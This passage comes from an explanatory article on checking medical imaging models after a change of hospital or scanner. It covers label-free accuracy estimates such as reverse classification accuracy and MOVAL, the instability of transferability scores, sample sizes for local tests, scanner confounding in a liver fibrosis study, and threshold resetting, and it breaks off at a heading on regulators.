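The method takes the highest Dice score on the reference scans as its estimate, so scores of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.55 give an estimate of 0.82. It uses the highest score because patients differ, and the second model may do badly on a reference scan that looks very different even if the outline is perfect. If the outline is bad, the second model should do badly on every reference scan.

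This can catch mistakes that confidence and consistency checks miss. If a model confidently outlines the spleen instead of the liver, the second model will learn to find spleens, and its outlines will hardly overlap with the experts' liver outlines.

One of the best choices for the second model was to warp the new scan to match a reference scan, moving the outline with it. This is slow, and it suits organs much better than lesions because the liver is in roughly the same place in every patient, while the position of a stroke varies widely.

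Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues (2025), in *ConfIC-RCA*, replaced the second model with networks that can segment a scan after seeing a few examples, without further training. They also select the reference scans that look most similar to the new one. They tested the method on ten medical imaging tasks covering various organs and image types, and report that it is accurate and much faster.

They also turn the estimate into an interval. For each new scan, they take a low and a high value from the spread of Dice scores on the reference scans. They then widen this range at each end by a margin, chosen so that the widened range contains the true Dice score for 90% of a separate set of scans with expert outlines (or whatever share the user wants). With a margin of 0.05, a range of 0.60 to 0.80 becomes an interval of 0.55 to 0.85.

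The 90% guarantee applies only if the new scans and the scans used to set the margin are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have come from the same hospital. A margin set on source scans therefore has no guarantee at a new hospital. A change of scanner can also make the estimated Dice itself too low, because the second model may fail on scans that look very different from the reference scans, even when the original outline was good.

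### Class-specific confidence

Average confidence and a single cut-off are nearly useless for segmentation in their basic form, because most of a scan is background. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence separately for each class and estimate the Dice score directly:

estimated Dice = 2 × (sum of lesion probabilities inside the outline) / (pixels in the outline + sum of lesion probabilities over the whole scan).

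The Dice estimate uses sums of the model's lesion probabilities in place of the expert's outline. Suppose a model outlines 100 pixels whose lesion probabilities add up to 80, and the probabilities outside the outline add up to another 20. The estimated Dice is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100), or 0.80. Before using the formula at the target, Li and colleagues tune the lesion probabilities, for example with a temperature or a cut-off that applies only to pixels the model classifies as lesion. They choose the setting that makes the estimated Dice match the real Dice on labelled source scans.

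The estimated Dice is still too high when the model confidently misses lesions. If 80 of the 100 pixels it outlines are lesion but the expert would have marked 160 in total, the true Dice is 160/260, or 0.62. The estimate stays near 0.80 because the missed pixels have probabilities close to zero.

### How far off the estimates were

Li and colleagues tested their tool, MOVAL, on four medical tasks with real changes of hospital or scanner:

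- *Skin lesions:* The model sorted images into seven types of lesion. It was trained on one collection and tested on seven others from different institutions.
- *Heart MRI:* The model outlined the two main chambers and the heart muscle, and moved from one site to four others.
- *Prostate MRI:* The model was built on 30 scans and tested on five other datasets.
- *Brain lesions:* The model was built on 88 stroke scans from a single scanner and tested on 565 scans from 12 others.

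The final version of MOVAL averages three estimates based on different measures of confidence. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true performance, in percentage points of accuracy or hundredths of Dice:

| Task | Measure | Uncorrected confidence | Thresholded confidence, one cut-off for all classes | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Accuracy | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Heart | Dice | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
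| Prostate | Dice | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions | Dice | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

The errors are small enough to be useful for the heart and the prostate, but an average error of 25 points for brain lesions could easily make a poor model look acceptable. The paper's average error for 3D segmentation, 7.7 points, hides this failure because it combines the brain and prostate results and gives artificial shifts as much weight as real ones. MOVAL's average error was only 2.1 points when the researchers created artificial shifts by distorting source brain scans, for instance by adding noise. Success on artificially altered images therefore isn't good evidence that an estimator will work on a hospital's own scans.

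The brain scans come from ATLAS, the pool of research cohorts described earlier, so the patients probably differed between scanners, as the images did. Lesion size alone had a large effect on Dice in the study by Truzman and colleagues. Hearts and prostates vary much less in size and position than lesions do, which may be why the accuracy estimates for those organs remained reliable.

For skin lesions, the error was small for accuracy, but when Li and colleagues used the same approach to estimate other measures, it averaged 14.7 points for AUROC and 23.0 points for sensitivity, the share of each lesion type that the model recognises. Most images in these collections show harmless moles, so an accuracy estimate can be close even when the hospital has little idea how many melanomas the model misses.

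Li and colleagues also used different combinations of estimates for different tasks and measures. They describe combining the best methods. If they picked those methods partly by their test results, the errors in the table are somewhat too low. A hospital with a new task would have to choose a combination without knowing how well it works on that task.

The tool needs little labelled source data. About 60 images per class were enough for classification, and 12 slices or six complete scans were enough for segmentation. Li and colleagues recommend a manual review if the estimate falls below the hospital's standard, if the different measures of confidence disagree strongly, or if the predicted share of each class is far from its share in the source data. These checks are sensible, but they might all miss a model that assigns high confidence to wrong predictions.

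### Which estimates suit which shift

| Kind of shift | Estimates that can hold | Estimates that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Thresholded or class-specific confidence, if confidence still goes with being right; agreement-on-the-line, if the points form a line | Uncorrected average confidence; any confidence estimate if the model becomes confidently wrong |
| Population | Calibrated confidence, if the source covered the same kinds of patient; reverse classification accuracy, if the reference scans did | Both, for kinds of patient that were missing |
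| Prevalence | Confidence reweighted for the new prevalence; reverse classification accuracy, which judges each scan separately | Average confidence; a single cut-off for all classes |
| Labelling | None | All |

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for acquisition shift and advise against relying on it when the patient populations differ. This advice is stricter than the theory requires, because a population shift doesn't harm a well-calibrated model if the source data covered every kind of patient at the new hospital. But a hospital with only unlabelled scans can't easily check that coverage.

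In theory, prevalence shift can be corrected by multiplying the model's probability for each class by that class's new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the pneumonia example, where prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, this lowers the probability of pneumonia for a film with a shadow from 75% to 25%. Recalculating the model's expected accuracy with the corrected probabilities gives 72%, which is correct for that kind of shift.

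However, the hospital needs to know the new prevalence, and nothing else can have changed. Sharma and Tapadiva tried a standard method that estimates the new prevalence from the model's own predictions and corrects for it. It lowered the average F1 score in all 18 combinations of target collection and cell proportions, because the change of equipment had altered the features too. *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on 185,432 cell images from patients with colorectal cancer. The correction sometimes improved classification and sometimes made it worse, and the paper's rule for predicting when to use it had an AUROC of only 0.61. Both studies tested whether the correction improves predictions, not accuracy estimates, but an accuracy estimate based on the same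 probabilities would probably have the same problem.

Adjusting the confidence for each class separately helps somewhat when prevalence changes. Li and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs, keeping only the two classes that had been rarest in training. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 27.0 points with one adjustment for all classes and 21.7 points with separate adjustments. The estimates were therefore still unusable after such an extreme change in prevalence.

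No method in the table can use unlabelled target scans to detect a difference in labelling between hospitals. Reverse classification accuracy compares outlines with expert ones, but if the experts worked at the source hospital, it only measures whether the model follows that hospital's rules. A model that follows them well would get a high estimate even at a hospital with different rules. The method could reveal the disagreement if the reference scans came from the target hospital, but the hospital could then use their labels to measure Dice directly.

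## How far the rankings can be trusted

Most results for individual scores come from the papers that introduced them. Researchers who tested existing scores without proposing their own have found much less stable rankings. This is partly a problem with the tests, because the reference ranking that a score has to predict can change from one small sample to the next.

### Seven scores on three medical tasks

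Chaves and colleagues ran the first independent test on medical images. They took ten ImageNet networks, ranging from small MobileNets to a vision transformer, and fine-tuned each one to recognise brain tumours on MRI, cancer in breast tissue and melanoma in skin images. The reference ranking was the networks' balanced accuracy on new images from the same collection. For each task they also tested the fine-tuned networks on an outside collection, which in the case of skin lesions consisted of smartphone photographs. These are the ranges of Kendall's tau over the seven scores:

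| Task | Same collection | Negative taus | Outside collection | Negative taus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | −0.18 to 0.58 | 1 of 7 | −0.42 to 0.20 | 4 of 7 |
| Breast tissue | −0.24 to 0.60 | 2 of 7 | 0.16 to 0.78 | 0 of 7 |
| Skin lesions | −0.29 to 0.33 | 4 of 7 | −0.16 to 0.91 | 4 of 7 |

No score did well on all three tasks, even on images from the same collection. Chaves and colleagues advise against relying on these scores for medical images yet.

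Chaves and colleagues ran two small follow-up tests to find out why the scores performed poorly. If the shift from everyday photographs to medical images were to blame, the scores should work better on networks that have already learned the medical task. Only the scores that compare a network's predictions with the labels did well, so the researchers concluded that the shift is not the main cause. They then tested whether having few classes was the problem by turning a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds into a choice between cats and dogs. All the correlations fell but stayed high.

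A third possible cause was the performance measure, since most designers of these scores aimed to predict plain accuracy. Claßen and colleagues later compared seven scores with reference rankings by accuracy and by AUROC, and found low agreement with both.

### Why the outside datasets looked easy

LEEP and NCE, the two scores that use only a model's predictions, did very well on the outside breast and skin collections. But Chaves and colleagues computed these scores using the labels of the outside images, on networks they had already fine-tuned for the task, and then measured accuracy on the same images.

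Negative conditional entropy (NCE) measures how uncertain the true label remains once the model's predicted class is known. If half the outside patients are sick, a network that is right on 90% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones has an NCE of −0.325, and one that is right on 70% of each has an NCE of −0.611. NCE and balanced accuracy are both calculated from the same four counts of right and wrong answers, so their similar rankings of the networks are unsurprising.

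A hospital with the labels to compute NCE in this situation could compute the accuracy instead, so the high correlations don't show that either score can predict how well a network will do on unlabelled images. Chaves and colleagues suspect that tasks with only two classes inflate the scores. On the outside brain scans, none of the seven had a tau above 0.20.

### What a tau from seven or ten models can show

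If a score has nothing to do with performance, every order of the candidates is equally likely, and it is possible to count exactly how often each tau would occur. This table gives the lowest tau that is hard to put down to luck, meaning that a random ranking would be at least that far from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time:

| Candidates | Pairs | Pairs that may be in the wrong order | Lowest convincing tau |
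|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | – | none |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 66 | 18 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 105 | 32 | 0.39 |

With four candidates, even a perfect ranking isn't statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test of Kendall's tau. With seven, a ranking needs a tau of at least 0.71 to be significant, which is only one more correctly ordered pair than a tau of 0.62.

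In the test by Chaves and colleagues, only two of the 21 taus for images from the same collection reach 0.51. If none of the scores were related to performance, we would still expect about one of the 21 to be that far from zero by chance. But a low tau from ten models doesn't show that a score is useless. Taus from random rankings of ten models have a standard deviation of 0.25, so a score with a modest real benefit would often fall short of 0.51.

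When a paper compares several scores, it is more likely that at least one will rank the models well by chance. If a researcher tests five useless, independent scores on seven models, the best of the five will have a tau of at least 0.52 about 30% of the time. Real scores often resemble each other, which lowers this figure, but most papers also try several targets and settings, which gives more chances for a high tau.

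A convincing tau on one target may also be a poor guide to the tau on the next. In the nuclei test by Talks and colleagues, the original H-score perfectly ranked the six candidate models for one target. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of doing that, so the result probably wasn't luck. But on the other three targets, the taus were 0.33, −0.05 and −0.14.

### 715,000 test set-ups

In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) measured how much the design of a test affects which transferability score performs best. They used everyday images, not medical ones. Each set-up in their study combined a target dataset, a pool of candidate models and a measure of the score's success, such as weighted tau.

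The segmentation set-ups covered every combination of one of 17 target datasets, a pool of 11 from the other 16 source models, and one of four measures, giving 17 × 4,368 × 4, or about 297,000 set-ups. A similar procedure with 19 ImageNet networks and nine classification targets gave another 418,000. All of these set-ups reuse the results of only 443 fine-tuned models, so they are far from 715,000 independent experiments.

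The researchers then took pairs of set-ups that differed in only one respect and compared how each set-up ranked the five scores. These are the average taus between the two rankings:

| What changed | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of candidates | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The target mattered most. The choice of models in the pool probably matters more than it appears to here, because any two pools of 11 drawn from the same 16 models share at least six.

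LogME was the best score in 56% of the segmentation set-ups, and NLEEP in only 4%. For classification, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%, but this result depended on the measure. NLEEP was best in 80% of the classification set-ups by weighted tau. When the measure was how well the top-ranked model performed compared with the best model, LogME was best in 53% and NLEEP in 30%. A hospital that plans to fine-tune only one model would care more about this second measure.

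Even the scores that did best in these large-scale comparisons may not work well on medical images. When Juodelyte and colleagues ranked network designs for medical targets, NLEEP was one of the scores that mostly placed worse designs above better ones.

Agostinelli and colleagues also showed that a trivial rule can score well in a common type of experiment. Researchers fix one model and predict which of 100 tasks it will do best on, where each task uses a different random subset of one dataset's classes. GBC had an average weighted tau of 0.90, but counting the classes, on the assumption that fewer classes make an easier task, achieved 0.87. When every task had the same number of classes, counting could not rank them, and GBC's tau fell to 0.54. LogME's tau, which had been the worst at −0.78, rose to 0.46.

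### Redrawing a sample of 27 images

A hospital could easily have labelled a different set of patients for the same target. Claßen and colleagues tested how much this affects the rankings on eight MedMNIST targets, using 12 source models for each target and the same network design throughout. They drew five random samples at each size, from 5% to 75% of the training images, and kept the class proportions the same in every sample.

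The smallest breast ultrasound samples had about 27 images each. On four of the five, LogME ranked a model trained on blood cell images first out of 12, and on the fifth it ranked the same model last. LEEP was steadier, but it ranked one of the abdominal CT models anywhere from first to fifth. The image type, task and class proportions were the same in every sample, so the rankings changed only because the samples contained different images.

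Stable scores can still be wrong. LEEP ranked the blood-cell model last on all five samples. After fine-tuning, however, the model came third out of 12 with all the training images, and sixth and tenth with two of the small samples.

The reference ranking can change with the sample of target images used for fine-tuning. Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned every source model on two different 5% samples of each target. For breast ultrasound, the tau calculated between the two resulting AUROC rankings is 0.02, so a score that predicted the first ranking perfectly would look useless when judged against the second. For blood cells, where 5% is about 600 images, the same calculation gives 0.67.

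The top of the breast ranking was steadier than you would expect from this tau. The abdominal CT model that LEEP ranked between first and fifth came second on both small samples and first with all 546 training images. The ImageNet model's rank varied more, from eleventh on one small sample to about fourth on the other.

The reference ranking also depended on the performance measure. With all the training images, a model pre-trained on colon tissue tied for second place on breast ultrasound by accuracy but came eleventh by AUROC. Claßen and colleagues searched for the best training settings separately for each measure. The differences between places can be small. On the 156 breast test images, the leader by accuracy got 138 right, and the four models tied for second each got 134. An accuracy of 85% on 156 images has a margin of error of almost six percentage points. The uncertainty in the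 gap between two models is often smaller, because both are tested on the same images, but a four-image difference is still weak evidence that one model is better.

Claßen and colleagues tested seven scores, but not LPFU, which performed best in the study by Juodelyte and colleagues. LPFU's good results come from one random sample per target, so nobody yet knows how much they would change with different samples.

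### LEEP and CC-FV across three studies

The conflict between studies is easy to see in segmentation, where three groups tested both LEEP and CC-FV:

| | Yang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Talks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target images | Abdominal and lung CT | Mostly MRI (OpenMind test) | Mitochondria under the microscope |
| Average tau of LEEP | 0.39 | −0.26 | 0.89 |
| Average tau of CC-FV | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
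| What the score had to predict | Dice after fine-tuning | Performance after fine-tuning | F1 without fine-tuning |
| Candidates | Models for other organs and tumours | Seven encoders trained without labels | Up to 15 models for mitochondria |
| Final layer | Trained for a different task | Random | Trained for the same task |
| Version of tau | Weighted | Weighted | Plain |

A reader of only one of these studies could conclude that LEEP is excellent, mediocre or worse than guessing.

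Most of the variation in LEEP's results has a plausible explanation. Talks and colleagues used direct transfer as the reference, which favours LEEP because LEEP compares a model's current predictions with the labels. With fine-tuned performance as the reference, LEEP's taus on the mitochondria images were much lower, and their range included the CT average. In the OpenMind test, LEEP was calculated from the predictions of an untrained decoder, so its negative average there is almost meaningless.

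CC-FV's poor result is harder to explain. Using direct transfer as the reference can't fully account for it, because CC-FV also didn't reliably predict how the mitochondria models ranked after fine-tuning. The mix of three network designs in the mitochondria pool might have distorted a feature-based score, but the nuclei pool contains only one design, and CC-FV's average tau there was −0.03. The remaining possible explanations are the microscope images themselves and differences in how each group implemented the score, and no published test separates the two.

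The version of tau also matters, though probably not enough to turn 0.89 into −0.26. Two papers that both report "weighted tau" may use different weights. If a ranking of seven models is perfect except that the best two are swapped, its plain tau is 0.90. With the common weighting by reciprocal ranks, it is 0.81, and with the weights in the revised topology paper from July, it is 0.62. Claßen and colleagues found differences of up to 0.23 between correlation measures applied to the same rankings.

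### What a wrong ranking costs

Whether an unstable ranking matters depends on how much the candidates differ. Claßen and colleagues published the AUROC of every fine-tuned model, which makes it possible to work out the regret for two simple rules. One is to pick a source at random, and the other is to always pick the ImageNet model. The last two columns show the second rule on the two 5% samples:

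| Target | AUROC, worst to best source | Regret, random source | Regret, ImageNet | ImageNet, sample 1 | ImageNet, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 0.839–0.916 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| Skin lesions | 0.925–0.981 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.968–0.993 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Abdominal CT, coronal | 0.977–0.990 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
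| Abdominal CT, axial | 0.979–0.992 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Abdominal CT, sagittal | 0.960–0.970 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Retinal OCT | 0.992–0.998 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood cells | 0.997–0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On blood cells with the full training set, choosing the worst source instead of the best lowers performance by only 0.002, so whether a score has a tau of −1 or 1 makes no noticeable difference. Averaging tau over all eight targets gives blood cells the same weight as breast ultrasound, where the choice of source can lower performance by 0.077.

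The ImageNet rule is hard to beat on most targets. Its largest regret on coronal CT is measured against a model trained on other slices through the same scans, which a hospital wouldn't normally have. Without such models, the regret on the two small samples would be 0.004 and zero. Breast ultrasound is the clear exception. With all the training images, the ImageNet rule was hardly better than a random choice. On the first small sample, it was much worse than a random choice, which would have lost only 0.056 on average.

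A useful score would do better than the ImageNet rule on targets like breast ultrasound, but the scores were least stable there. The blood-cell model, which LogME usually ranked first, had a regret of 0.049 on one small sample and 0.062 on the other, where a random choice averaged 0.038.

A useful score can also have a low tau. On one of the nuclei targets in the study by Talks and colleagues, LEEP had a tau of only 0.14 but a linear correlation with performance of 0.94. This can happen when a score separates the bad models from the good ones but puts several almost equally good models in the wrong order, in which case the regret would be small.

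Agostinelli and colleagues used a relative version of regret, which divides the performance of the chosen model by that of the best one. In the earlier stroke example, choosing the model with a Dice of 0.74 over the one with 0.78 gives a ratio of 0.95. The ratio is less informative for AUROC, because a model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Even the worst source for breast ultrasound gets a ratio of 0.92. It is clearer to report the difference between the chosen and best models' performance, along with the range from worst to best.

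### A procedure for testing a ranking

The five repeated samples that Claßen and colleagues drew are a good starting point for a better test of a score. However, the researchers sampled images by class without accounting for patients. Several images of one patient can look very similar, so it is safer to sample whole patients.

1. Before computing anything, write down the candidates, the score, its settings, whether high values are good, and the performance measure that matters clinically. This prevents anyone from reversing a score after seeing the results.
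2. Choose a simple baseline, such as the ImageNet model or the model with the best average rank on other tasks.
3. Draw a random half of the labelled patients, keeping the proportion of each class about the same. Compute the score for every candidate on this half, and repeat at least 100 times with new random halves.
4. Count how often each candidate comes first and how often it reaches the top three.
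5. If the candidates' true performance is known, record the regret of the first choice each time, and compare its average with the regret of the baseline and of a random choice.
6. Repeat the fine-tuning on several samples as well, to see how far the reference ranking moves on its own.

A hospital can do the first four steps with little computing time, because the features or predictions are already stored and most scores take only seconds to compute. The last two steps require fine-tuning every candidate, so they are for researchers evaluating a score.

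Halves are a sensible size because, if the score were a simple average over patients, it would be expected to vary as much across random halves as across entirely new samples of the full size. Real scores are more complicated, and H-score in particular may behave worse on half the data, so the match is only approximate. Drawing patients with replacement, another common method, creates duplicates. This would inflate any score based on nearest neighbours, such as LPFU, because an image's nearest neighbour could be its own copy.

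In the earlier stroke example, models A, B, C and D had measured Dice scores of 0.78, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.41. Suppose a score ranks A first in 55 of 100 random halves, B in 40 and C in five. Its average regret is 0.40 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.022. A baseline of always using B would lose 0.04, and a random choice would lose 0.13 on average. The score is worth using in this example, mostly because it never ranks D first. A hospital that saw only the counts should treat A and B as tied.

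## Confirming the choice with a small local test

A stable ranking can still put an inadequate model first, and label-free accuracy estimates can be badly wrong at a new hospital. To find out whether a shortlisted model is good enough, the hospital has to run it on images from some of its own patients and compare the output with experts' labels. The experts should label the images without seeing the model's output, because someone who starts from the model's outline will tend to agree with it. Before seeing any results, the hospital should also decide what performance it requires.

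### How many patients

Suppose a hospital tests a cancer detector on 50 patients with confirmed cancer, and the detector finds 45 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 50 patients might have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share p of n patients, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. These are the intervals for a measured sensitivity of 90%:

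| Cancers found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, detecting 45 of 50 positive cases is not quite enough evidence that a model meets the requirement, but detecting 180 of 200 is. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many patients.

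Only patients with cancer count towards sensitivity. In a screening programme where one person in 100 has cancer, finding 200 cancers would take about 20,000 consecutive patients. A hospital would normally collect past cancer cases from its records instead, and add a separate sample of healthy patients to measure specificity. The records may leave out cancers that doctors missed, so the test can slightly overstate the model's performance. The hospital also has to use its real prevalence, not the share of cancers in the sample, to work out how many flagged patients will have cancer.

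When two detectors run on the same patients, only the patients on whom they disagree help show which detector is better. Suppose one detector finds 45 of the 50 cancers and the other finds 41. If the first finds six that the second misses, and the second finds two that the first misses, the comparison depends on just eight patients. If the detectors were equally good, eight disagreements would still split at least this unevenly 29% of the time.

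### Two segmentation models on the same 20 scans

Segmentation gives more information per patient, because each scan has its own Dice score. To compare two models, the hospital runs both on the same scans and takes the difference in Dice for each scan. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.08 over 20 scans, the 95% interval for the average difference extends

2.09 × 0.08/√20 = 0.037,

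or about 0.04, on either side. (The multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96 because the standard deviation is itself an estimate from only 20 scans.) If one model leads by 0.06, it is probably better. A lead of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 64 scans.

Testing both models on the same scans makes the margin of error much smaller, because a lesion that is hard to outline usually lowers both scores. If each model's Dice has a standard deviation of 0.20, testing the models on two separate groups of 20 patients would give a margin of error of about 0.13 for the difference between them.

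The same 20 scans are much less useful for judging whether the better model is good enough. If Dice has a standard deviation of 0.20 across scans, an average of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.83. The average can also look acceptable when the model fails completely on a few scans, so someone should look at the worst outlines.

### Which patients to include

A good overall result can hide poor performance on one scanner. Suppose the 200 cancers in the first example include 160 from an old scanner and 40 from a new one. The detector finds 152 of the 160 and 28 of the 40, or 180 of 200 overall. Its sensitivity is 95% on the old scanner but only 70% (interval 55% to 82%) on the new one.

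The hospital should decide in advance how many patients with and without cancer to take from each scanner and site, and choose them at random within each group. Equal numbers from each scanner give equally precise results. To get the overall sensitivity, the hospital weights each scanner's sensitivity by that scanner's share of all the hospital's cancer patients.

A small local test can't include enough cancers for every combination of characteristics. Two scanners, two sites and three age groups make 12 combinations, so 50 cancers in each would require 600 in total. It makes more sense to set quotas for the one or two differences most likely to matter, such as a new scanner or a kind of patient that the source data lacked, and to check the other groups only for large problems.

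### When the scanner predicts the disease

Scanners at one hospital are often used for different groups of patients, for example because a specialist clinic sends its sickest patients to one machine. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied how this affects a test. They used 460 MRI examinations from three scanners to predict the stage of fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. The share of patients with cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, was 38% on scanner A, 61% on B1 and 52% on B2. Ranking the patients by scanner alone gives an AUROC of 0.61 for cirrhosis, so, as in the earlier chest X-ray study, a program could do better than chance without detecting disease.

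One of their models was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used 198 measurements of the liver's shape, brightness and texture. Its AUROC for cirrhosis on B2 was 0.726 when its training data included other patients from B2, but 0.171, far below chance, when they trained it only on A and B1.

The cause was a software error. In 115 of the 460 examinations, the program had cropped an area outside the liver, which set nearly all the measurements to zero. On A and B1, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the forest could learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On B2, none of the 22 affected patients had cirrhosis. A forest trained on some B2 patients could learn this exception, which hid the problem. After the researchers corrected the error, the two AUROCs were 0.568 and 0.519, so some of the original 0.726 had come from the error.

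They then deliberately corrupted the measurements in 24 ways and checked whether a test using the C index would detect it. The C index is the probability that, of two patients at different stages, the model gives the higher score to the one with more advanced disease. It never changed by more than 0.013 when the training data included every scanner, but it fell by up to 0.090 when the corrupted scanner was absent from training.

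The choice of test also affected which model looked better. The forest's rival was a deep network that used a single type of MRI image. Here the researchers compared only patients from the same scanner, so recognising the scanner could not help:

| Test | Deep network, C index | Random forest, C index |
|---|---|---|
| Training data included the test scanner | 0.750 | 0.723 |
| Training data excluded the test scanner | 0.646 | 0.561 |

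The gap in the first row is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap in the second row is not. A hospital whose scanner is new to the developer should ask for results like those in the second row. In its own test, the hospital should calculate performance separately for each scanner before averaging.

Each scanner also needs enough patients with and without the condition. B2 had only five patients without substantial fibrosis, so each of them accounted for a fifth of the AUROC on that task. Pritha and colleagues also tested a model that averaged the forest's and the deep network's scores. Over six combinations of scanner and task, its mean AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.627 for the deep network alone. Without the B2 fibrosis task, the means were 0.628 and 0.639, so the deep network alone scored higher.

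### Keeping the test patients separate

A hospital that picks the best of several models on a set of patients can't use the same patients to measure how good that model is. Suppose four models each find 80% of cancers, and the hospital tests all of them on the same 50 patients with cancer. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the four will appear to find about 86% on average, just by luck. Real models often miss the same cancers, which reduces the effect, but adding candidates increases it.

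The same problem arises if the hospital uses the test patients to fine-tune the model, set its threshold or decide when to stop training. It can also arise if a model fails and the hospital keeps adjusting it and retesting it on the same patients until it passes. Those patients have then become part of the tuning, so the final test needs new ones.

The liver study may be an example, because the researchers had checked earlier versions of the deep network on B2 during development. In the final comparison, the network's AUROC for cirrhosis on B2 was 0.717 without B2 in the training data and 0.587 with it. On each of the other two scanners, the network did much worse when that scanner was left out of training. Pritha and colleagues see this as consistent with B2 having guided the design. Chance may also have contributed, because AUROCs from single training runs without B2 ranged from 0.475 to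 0.726.

The data has to be split into training and test sets by patient, not by image. In a second experiment, Pritha and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose network's features could be used to detect cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. With a random split, patches from one patient could appear in both training and testing, and the AUROC was 0.998. When they kept each patient's patches together, it fell to 0.849. For two networks trained on tissue images, the AUROC fell by at most 0.015.

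These rules make it hard for a hospital with few labels to decide how to use them, because labels can also improve the model. When Pritha and colleagues added 40 labelled examinations from scanner A to the forest's training data, its AUROC for substantial fibrosis on the remaining scanner A patients rose from 0.566 to 0.773. For cirrhosis on B2, the same number of labels raised the AUROC only from 0.533 to 0.595. The hospital with 20 outlined stroke scans could use them to improve a model or to test one, but it would have to outline more to do both.

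### Poor ranking or a badly placed threshold

If a classifier does badly in the local test, the hospital needs to know whether the model ranks patients poorly or whether its threshold is in the wrong place. In this invented example, each model gives scores to three healthy and three sick patients, and the threshold from the source hospital is 0.5:

| Model | Healthy patients | Sick patients | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | Balanced accuracy at the best threshold |
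|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 1.00 | 50% | 100% |
| Q | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.67 | 50% | 67% |

The two models look equally bad at the old threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes model P perfectly accurate, but model Q is inaccurate at every threshold.

The glaucoma models that Rahman and colleagues tested had both problems. Their average AUROC was much lower on unfamiliar collections, as described earlier, and the thresholds chosen on source images transferred poorly. Sensitivity fell from 0.831 to 0.726 and specificity from 0.870 to 0.506, so the models flagged about half of the healthy eyes. Some of the thresholds were almost arbitrary, because on one source collection 13 of 15 networks separated the validation images perfectly, which left many equally good thresholds to choose from.

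Rahman and colleagues then reset each threshold using 10% of the target images (48 to 70 images) and tested it on the other 90%. The new threshold was the one that maximised sensitivity plus specificity on the smaller set. They repeated this with 200 random splits:

| | Source threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.726 | 0.609 |
| Specificity | 0.506 | 0.670 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.616 | 0.639 |

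The models raised fewer false alarms but missed more glaucoma, and the gain in balanced accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Increasing the share of labeled target images from 5% to 30% only raised balanced accuracy from 0.634 to 0.645. On G1020, where the AUROC was about 0.5, a new threshold made no useful difference.

The new thresholds would not be good enough for screening. If 3.5% of people have glaucoma, only about 6% of those flagged would have it. Rahman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to reach a required sensitivity instead, though they did not test this. A threshold that catches 45 of 50 local cases could catch noticeably fewer than 90% of future ones, so it needs testing on new patients.

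A model that ranks cases poorly needs to be replaced or modified. When Rahman and colleagues retrained the networks, without any target labels, on photographs with standardised colour and brightness, the average AUROC on unfamiliar collections rose from 0.702 to 0.755. Training on two source collections together gave 0.695, no better than the average of training on each one alone.

In the liver study, the main problem depended on the scanner. These are the deep network's results for cirrhosis on scanners that were absent from its training data:

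| Scanner | AUROC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Accuracy after tuning the threshold | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.571 | 61.8% | 64.3% | 61.8% |
| B1 | 0.678 | 39.1% | 73.9% | 60.9% |
| B2 | 0.717 | 47.9% | 71.2% | 52.1% |

A new threshold made a useless classifier moderately useful on B1 and B2, but it barely helped on A, because the network ranked patients there only slightly better than chance. Pritha and colleagues don't describe testing the tuned thresholds on separate patients, so the gains may be somewhat overestimated.

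### What regulators and radiology bodies ask for

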